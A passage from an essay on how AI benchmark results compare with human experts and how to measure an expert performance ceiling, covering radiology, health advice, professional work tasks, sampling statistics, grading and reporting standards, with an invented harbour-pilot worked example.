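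### Medical cases

Radiologists do much better in their own specialty. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Two experienced radiologists chose cases that had one clear diagnosis and needed no laboratory results to confirm it. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each had to name the single most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

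| Group or model | Score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

GPT-5 had recently passed Japan's medical licensing exam comfortably, but on these images it did far worse than doctors still in training. Unlike licensing examiners, the researchers chose cases that separate novices from experts. The test therefore measures the gap on hard cases, and the gap would presumably be smaller on the routine scans that make up most of a radiologist's day.

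The models improved quickly. In November 2025, two months after the first results, the same team tested a new Google model on the same 50 cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 51% through Google's website and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's developer interface.

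Whether Gemini surpassed the trainees is less clear. In the original study, the trainees scored 57% on CT scans, 58% on MRI scans and 53% on X-rays, so their overall score of 45% can't be the average of those three numbers. Weighting them by the number of cases gives about 56%, and a separate breakdown by part of the body gives about 55%. The same calculation reproduces GPT-5's overall score almost exactly, so the problem seems to lie in the trainees' figures. If 45% is correct, Gemini's better result puts it about a third of the way from the trainees to the radiologists, but if 56% is correct, Gemini only matches the trainees.

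The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a larger version the team has since built, with 200 cases. The researchers tested 16 models on it against a panel of radiologists. This time, the models and radiologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earned full points if correct and lost the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero.

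The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and came close to the radiologists.

An invented example shows how accuracy and score can differ so much. The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. Suppose two readers each get 120 of the 200 cases right, always with full confidence. The first is confidently wrong about the other 80 and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The second is confidently wrong about 30 and admits to not knowing the other 50, scoring 1,200 − 300 = 900. Both are 60% accurate, but a hospital would much rather employ the second. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored far better if they had guessed less.

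The radiologists earned less than half the available points, so Claude Fable 5's score of 38% was 77% of theirs.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests written advice instead of images. Arora, Wei and colleagues collected 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for grading the replies. Replies that physicians wrote without AI scored well below those of the best models. Given model replies to work from, physicians could improve on those by models from September 2024, but not on those by models from April 2025.

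The HealthBench criteria award points for each relevant item in a reply, and busy doctors tend to write short answers, so the physicians' low scores don't show that their advice was worse in every respect. Internists in Schmidt and Boshuizen's memory experiment similarly scored lower than students because they summarised. But physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so the items were ones that doctors consider worth mentioning. Brevity is also a weaker explanation for the physicians' failure to improve the newer models' replies.

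### Whole pieces of work

A professional's job usually involves producing something with no answer key, such as a contract, a spreadsheet or a building plan. *GDPval*, a paper from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), had experts judge such work directly. The researchers recruited professionals from 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. Each had at least four years' experience and a record of promotion or recognition, and had to pass an interview and a quiz.

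These experts turned their own past work into tasks, each with a request, any files needed and the finished product. A task took an expert seven hours on average, and some took weeks. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's, without being told which was which. A comparison took more than an hour.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure counts ties as well as wins, so a model equal to the human would score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 55%. The best result has since risen to roughly 74%, well above that level.

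The judging has some weaknesses. Two experts who compared the same pair of products agreed only 71% of the time. Experts could also sometimes guess which product a model had made, because Grok occasionally named itself. The tasks also suit models because each request contains all the background the worker needs. In most jobs, people have to find out what a client wants and ask colleagues for information. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less background, its work got worse.

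GDPval compares AI models with good professionals, but its win rates don't show how a model would do against the very best ones. The Bradley–Terry model can estimate this by giving each competitor a strength and taking the odds of winning as the ratio of the two strengths. Ignoring ties, an AI model that wins 74% of the time has odds of about 2.8 to 1 against the GDPval experts. If the top practitioners in an occupation would beat the same experts 85% of the time (odds of 5.7 to 1), their odds against the AI model would be 5.7 to 2.8, so they would win about two times in three. But if they would beat the experts only 70% of the time, the AI model would be slightly ahead of them. The result depends on how much better the top practitioners are than other experienced professionals, which probably varies a lot between occupations.

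The company Artificial Analysis has run newer models on a version of the test. It reports the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess that also works from wins and losses. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* has Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,830. A gap of 36 points means Opus would win about 55% of comparisons with Fable, and the margins of error are about 25 points either way. Elo ratings are good for ranking models, but they don't show how a model compares with people unless human work is rated on the same scale.

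The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Evaluators give the same project to an AI agent and judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

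That is a very large improvement in 13 months, but the freelancer's work was still better on most projects. Freelancers are a reasonable stand-in for ordinary practitioners, since a client chose and paid them. They aren't necessarily the best in their field, so 41.3% probably overstates how often the model would match a top practitioner.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

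Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so the outcome depended on which humans the models were compared with. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that they would struggle to correct these faults without help. The standard is Epoch's own view of good work, and another employer might have accepted some of what it rejected. But few other studies use a standard so clearly above minimum competence.

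### Does the type of task explain the differences?

The table lists the human result and the best model's result for each study that has both. In the last three rows, the human work is the standard.

| Task | Source | Human result | Best model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance questions | De Silva and colleagues | 45% on average, 67.5% for the best of nine | 80% |
| Physics calculations | Chandra and colleagues | Several specialists' solutions contained errors | 98% |
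| Diagnosis from images, 50 cases | Datta and colleagues | 83% | 57% |
| Diagnosis from images, 200 cases | The Decoder | 988.7 points | 758 points |
| Office and other computer work | Patwardhan and colleagues | An experienced professional's work | As good or better in 47.6% of comparisons, since risen to roughly 74% |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | The paid freelancer's work | At least as good on 41.3% of projects |
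| Research group's own work | Epoch AI | The standard expected of employees | No task met the standard |

Models lead experts by the most on questions with one checkable answer, and mostly compare less well on whole pieces of work. Differences between models can't explain this, because a single model can show the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the physics problems but matched the freelancer on only about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Nearly all freelancers would fail to solve the physics problems, so the projects can't simply be harder.

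One reason is that a client may reject a whole project because one part is bad. Suppose a project has 20 parts and a model does each one acceptably 95% of the time. If mistakes in different parts are independent, the whole project will be acceptable only 36% of the time. If the model did each part acceptably 99% of the time, that would rise to 82%. This could help explain both the low starting score on the Remote Labor Index and its rapid rise.

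Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both partial and complete success on 122 long tasks from professional work. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.1% and passed 42.6%. Much of the models' work was therefore good but incomplete or flawed, as in Epoch AI's study. People also make mistakes in long projects, but can often notice and fix them before handing the work over.

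The type of task doesn't fully explain how experts compare with models. Each case in the radiology test has one right answer, like a multiple-choice question, yet the radiologists easily beat every model in 2025. Models were much weaker at interpreting images than text, and the researchers had chosen cases that only experienced people tend to get right.

The choice of people matters at least as much. The radiologists were certified specialists working on problems from their own specialty. The maintenance practitioners, whom the models beat on average, did not specialize in diagnosing faults. If De Silva and colleagues had tested the engineers who wrote the rules, the human score might have been far higher. The physicists are the clearest case of models overtaking specialists on their own subject, but the evidence comes from the specialists' corrected mistakes, not from a test they sat.

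Results on one type of task are also a poor guide to results on another. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

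## How should an expert ceiling be measured?

To measure an expert ceiling, researchers have to decide whom to test and how many, what to ask them, under what conditions they work, and who grades the results. Each decision can raise or lower the measured ceiling even if the profession's skill stays the same.

### Choosing the people

Credentials are the easiest way to select experts. In the group recruited to represent experts for *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, about 74% had doctorates, 18% master's degrees and 8% only bachelor's degrees. The researchers also gave participants questions from their own fields, which may matter more than the degree. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* warns that expertise in one area of radiology doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

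Credentials can keep beginners out of an expert group, but they are a poor way to find its best members. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people with a relevant qualification judged 85% of wounds correctly, compared with 73% for people with little work experience, but years of experience had no significant effect. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear difference in accuracy by title, affiliation or age among 76 people who answered questions about natural resources.

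Researchers could instead identify top experts by asking their colleagues who is best. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine and ecology. In six workshops, participants rated one another's expertise and then estimated quantities whose true values the researchers knew. The ratings closely matched participants' self-ratings, even when participants knew one another only from introductions of about a minute. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly, and none of the 12 correlations between the two was statistically significant.

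Reputation may still help identify accurate experts. Each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions, too few to detect a modest relationship. In four of the six workshops, participants with higher ratings tended to be more accurate after discussing the questions. Peer nomination is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist.

A record of results is more direct evidence, but it contains a lot of luck. Several American states publish death rates for individual heart surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* covers 614 of these surgeons, whose average death rate after bypass surgery was 1.68%. If all of them had exactly that risk and operated on 100 patients each, about 113 would have a perfect record by chance. (Patients' online ratings are no substitute, since they had almost no correlation with the death rates.)

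The best approach is probably to shortlist people by qualifications, nominations and results, then give them a qualifying test, as Patwardhan and colleagues did for GDPval. The qualifying test needs different questions from the main test, or the group's score will include the luck that helped its members qualify.

### Average, best or panel?

The ceiling can mean the average score of the selected group, the score of its best member, or the score of a panel that discusses each question and gives one answer. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows how much this choice matters. About 40 strong mathematics students and subject specialists formed eight teams, which had 4.5 hours to solve 23 very hard problems. The average team solved 19% and the best about 26%. The teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one of them solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, which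 newer models have long since overtaken, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the best.

Epoch AI considers the 35% too generous to people, because they get eight attempts at each problem and the model gets one. The score also differs from what a panel of all 40 would have achieved, because a panel has to decide which member is right. Suppose five experts each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote would be right 84% of the time, but at least one expert would be right 99.8% of the time. On questions with four options, at least one of five people guessing at random would be right 76% of the time.

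Combining experts' opinions often works well. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the experts' pooled forecast ranked in the top half for accuracy on 36 of 44 questions, and its average rank was better than any regular participant's. Burgman and colleagues found that the group's average estimates were about as good as those of its most highly regarded member, or better. But they compared the group's estimates after discussion with the individual's estimates before it, and discussion improved accuracy in every workshop. A panel also can't correct a mistake that all its members share, as Dooskin found with practitioners who predicted the results of A/B tests.

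The expert group's average score should be the main figure, because it estimates how a typical top practitioner would do and its uncertainty is easy to calculate. Researchers who want to claim that a model surpasses a whole profession should also compare it with a panel of experts.

### How the best score depends on the number tested

The best score in a group tends to rise with the number of people in it. If skill follows a normal curve, the chance that all n people fall below a level x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the share of the profession below x. The expected best is then:

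∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, where x is measured in standard deviations from the mean. The integral has no simple solution, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its values. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates how much the best score varies from one group to another. The last column of the table applies these results to an invented exam on which top specialists average 160 points with a standard deviation of 10.

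| People tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Standard deviation of the best | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 172 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 175 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.46 | 182 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 185 |

A model that scored 178 would probably beat the best of 10 specialists but lose to the best of 50 from the same profession.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments for AI research. It recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with less than half the computing time, a ratio of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). With an average of three experts per task, the expected best is only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a larger group would probably have set a higher standard. The published range covers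 the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, but apparently not the choice of experts. However, the study compared the best human attempt with the model's average over six runs, which favours the humans.

A fixed percentile does not depend on group size. The 90th percentile of top specialists is 1.28 standard deviations above their mean whether researchers test 20 people or 200, though a larger group gives a more precise estimate. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) similarly place a model on the distribution of human scores in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with people in general. They considered requiring the model to match the highest score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

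### Retesting the winner

The top scorer is usually both skilled and lucky. On a new set of questions, the expected score is:

group mean + reliability × (first score − group mean)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose ten specialists' true accuracies average 85%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The table treats scores as normally distributed.

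| Questions | Reliability | Expected top score | Same person's expected score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.33 | 95.6% | 88.6% |
| 200 | 0.72 | 92.3% | 90.2% |

On a 40-question test, luck adds about seven points to the top score. If a researcher reported 95.6% as the ceiling, a model that scored 92% would look worse than the best specialist, even though it would probably beat that specialist on a second test.

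*Human judgement forecasting tournaments* reports on nine public health practitioners who took part in two forecasting contests. Their results in one barely correlated with their results in the other. Nine people are too few to prove much, but treating the winner of the first contest as the profession's ceiling would clearly have been a mistake.

### Tasks and working conditions

Models and people should answer the same questions. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022), Cowley, Natter and colleagues also recommend a small trial run to find unclear instructions, and a random order of questions so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. The questions should be new, so that models haven't seen them in training, and hard enough that even the best people score below the maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn designed tasks on which the best achievable score is far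 higher than an expert's.

Nobody specialises in every subject on a broad exam. None of the eight FrontierMath teams had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects. Researchers can send each question to a specialist, as *SciPredict* did, but they are then comparing one model with a group of specialists. That comparison is appropriate for a claim about the profession's knowledge, but too demanding for a claim about replacing one practitioner.

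Burnell and colleagues want people and models to have the same instructions, response format and tools. Identical rules can still favour one side. A closed-book exam, for example, favours models because they have memorised much of the literature that professionals look up. Chandra and colleagues say that one of their physics problems would be impossible for a human to attempt without the paper that explains its notation. A person's score without that paper would not measure their ability in physics.

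To measure how well experts do their jobs, researchers should allow them their usual reference books, software and web access, and give the model equivalent tools. Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Measuring human skill requires such a ban, but many professionals now work with AI, so researchers should score experts with AI separately.

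A generous time limit based on how long the work normally takes is fairer to experts than an exam's time limit. The FrontierMath teams had a little under an hour of one person's time per problem if they divided the work evenly, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes. Epoch AI thinks the teams might have done substantially better with more time.

Preparation can undo some of the forgetting that lowers practitioners' exam scores. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field and writing a short review of it before starting.

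Experts also need a reason to try hard. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people made decisions with AI, found that 47 of the 88 papers describing their payments mentioned both a fixed fee and a bonus. Epoch AI paid the top three teams prizes of $400 to $1,000 and other participants $150. Sums like these may motivate a student more than a senior surgeon, so researchers should also ask participants how hard they tried.

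### Grading answers that may beat the key

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a way to resolve conflicts between a model's answer and the answer key. A physicist from the relevant subfield first checks that the question makes sense and the official solution is correct. If either is faulty, the physicist records a benchmark error, and the researchers drop the question or, on some benchmarks, try to repair it. Otherwise, the physicist checks the model's answer and attributes the mistake to the grader if the answer is right, or to the model if it is wrong.

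Auditors should review the human experts' rejected answers in the same way. If they review only the model's, they will credit the model for correct answers that the answer key wrongly rejects, but not a person who gave the same answers. They should also check a random sample of accepted answers, because a model can repeat an error in the key.

Essays, designs and plans have no answer key, so researchers can use blind comparisons of model and human work, like GDPval's. A model's win rate can't exceed 100%, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that researchers could keep measuring by replacing the human work with stronger work by models.

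These comparisons take a lot of expert time. In the GDPval study, each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. This required 1,980 comparisons and more than 1,980 hours of work per model. An automated grader was much cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%).

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used an AI judge for its main results. Three AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, which shows that their preferences are similar but not that they are right. GPT-4o's high marks for the failed Polish judgments are a reason to keep human experts as the final graders and to give them enough time to find errors in work that looks convincing.

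Expert graders can share a mistaken belief, so real outcomes are a better test when they are available. Researchers can check a diagnosis against a later biopsy, or a prediction about a court case against the ruling. These outcomes can take years to arrive, and researchers need many cases because a good decision can still turn out badly.

### What researchers should report

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for such studies in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. It covers test design, recruitment, analysis and documentation, and recommends calculating the sample size in advance, avoiding biased recruitment, and giving participants enough time and a good incentive. They also reviewed 115 existing human baselines, found that small samples were a common problem, and concluded that current methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough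 to establish reliably how models compare with people.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on this work for a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Most of what they require for human baselines would suit any profession:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- their scores, with the uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's
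- how much time they had and used, what tools they could use and what motivated them

Under the reporting standard, a report without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three AI developers' reports from spring 2025. The developers reported many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few from all three reports. Burnell and colleagues go further and ask for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

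### Is a ceiling worth measuring?

Hiring twenty top specialists for 16 hours each at an assumed $300 an hour would cost $96,000, which is too much for many university groups, though not for a company that trains frontier models. Researchers can save money by giving each specialist only some of the questions, but each person's score then depends more on luck. McCaslin and colleagues accept cost as a reason for having no human baseline, provided that the report gives supporting details. Researchers who can't afford a baseline can still report the pass mark, as long as they don't call it expert level.

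Disagreement among experts is a more serious difficulty. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that some scores can change severalfold depending on which doctor's answers serve as the reference. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that such disagreement can make a weak system look as good as an expert.

Suppose that specialists agree on 60 of 100 cases and split evenly between two diagnoses on the other 40. An expert who gets every clear case right and matches the answer key on about half of the disputed ones will score about 80. A weaker model that gets 48 clear cases right and also matches half of the disputed ones will score about 68. The disputed cases have reduced a gap of 20 percentage points on clear cases to about 12 overall, and luck could reduce it further. Testers can still measure expert performance despite such disagreement by having several experts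 answer each case and reporting results separately for clear and disputed cases.

A human ceiling may also be the wrong target. A patient in a town with no specialist needs to know whether a model is better than the care available there, and an aircraft maker may need an error rate lower than any engineer can achieve. Where models already outperform experts, the ceiling no longer shows how much the models could improve. It is still useful as a fixed reference point, since the best model changes every few months. A company that claims its model performs at expert level should have to measure expert performance, because it chose that comparison.

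### A worked example

In the invented study of harbour pilots, five top pilots averaged 184 out of 200. If the standard deviation of their scores was 9, the 95% confidence interval for the average score of top pilots in general would be 173 to 195, which is too wide to be very useful. If the researcher repeats the study with more top pilots and 200 new questions of equal difficulty, the report should begin with the methods.

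| What to report | Harbour pilot exam |
|---|---|
| Top practitioners | 20 pilots with at least ten years' experience, nominated by colleagues, who passed a separate qualifying test |
| Ordinary practitioners | 60 pilots from 85 invited at random from the register |
| Candidates | All 900 who sat the official exam |
| Model | Model A, without web search, average of ten runs |
| Conditions | Closed book, four hours, no AI assistance |
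| Preparation and pay | 40 paid hours of revision for top pilots, none for ordinary pilots; $200 an hour, with a bonus for high scores |
| Grading | Official key; two examiners reviewed disputed answers without knowing who gave them |

Model A scored 150, with a 95% range of 138 to 162.

| Reference point | Score out of 200 (95% range) | Model A's score relative to it (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 120 (114 to 126) | +30 (+17 to +43) |
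| Ordinary practitioner | 128 (123 to 133) | +22 (+9 to +35) |
| Average candidate | 138 (137 to 139) | +12 (0 to +24) |
| Top practitioner, average of 20 | 181 (177 to 185) | −31 (−44 to −18) |
| Best top practitioner, on a second paper | 191 (183 to 195) | −41 (−54 to −28) |

The best pilot scored 194 at first, so the table gives the retest score. The pass mark's range reflects disagreement among the ten judges who set it, although the regulator applies exactly 120. The ranges for groups of pilots and candidates reflect chance in who took part, while those for Model A and the best pilot reflect chance in which questions they were asked. The last column combines the uncertainty in both scores, treating their errors as independent.

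On this closed-book exam, Model A is clearly better than ordinary pilots and worse than top pilots. Its lead over the average candidate is less certain, because the estimated range for that lead extends down to zero. To find out how the model compares with pilots at work, the researcher would have to repeat the test with the charts, tide tables and software that pilots normally use.
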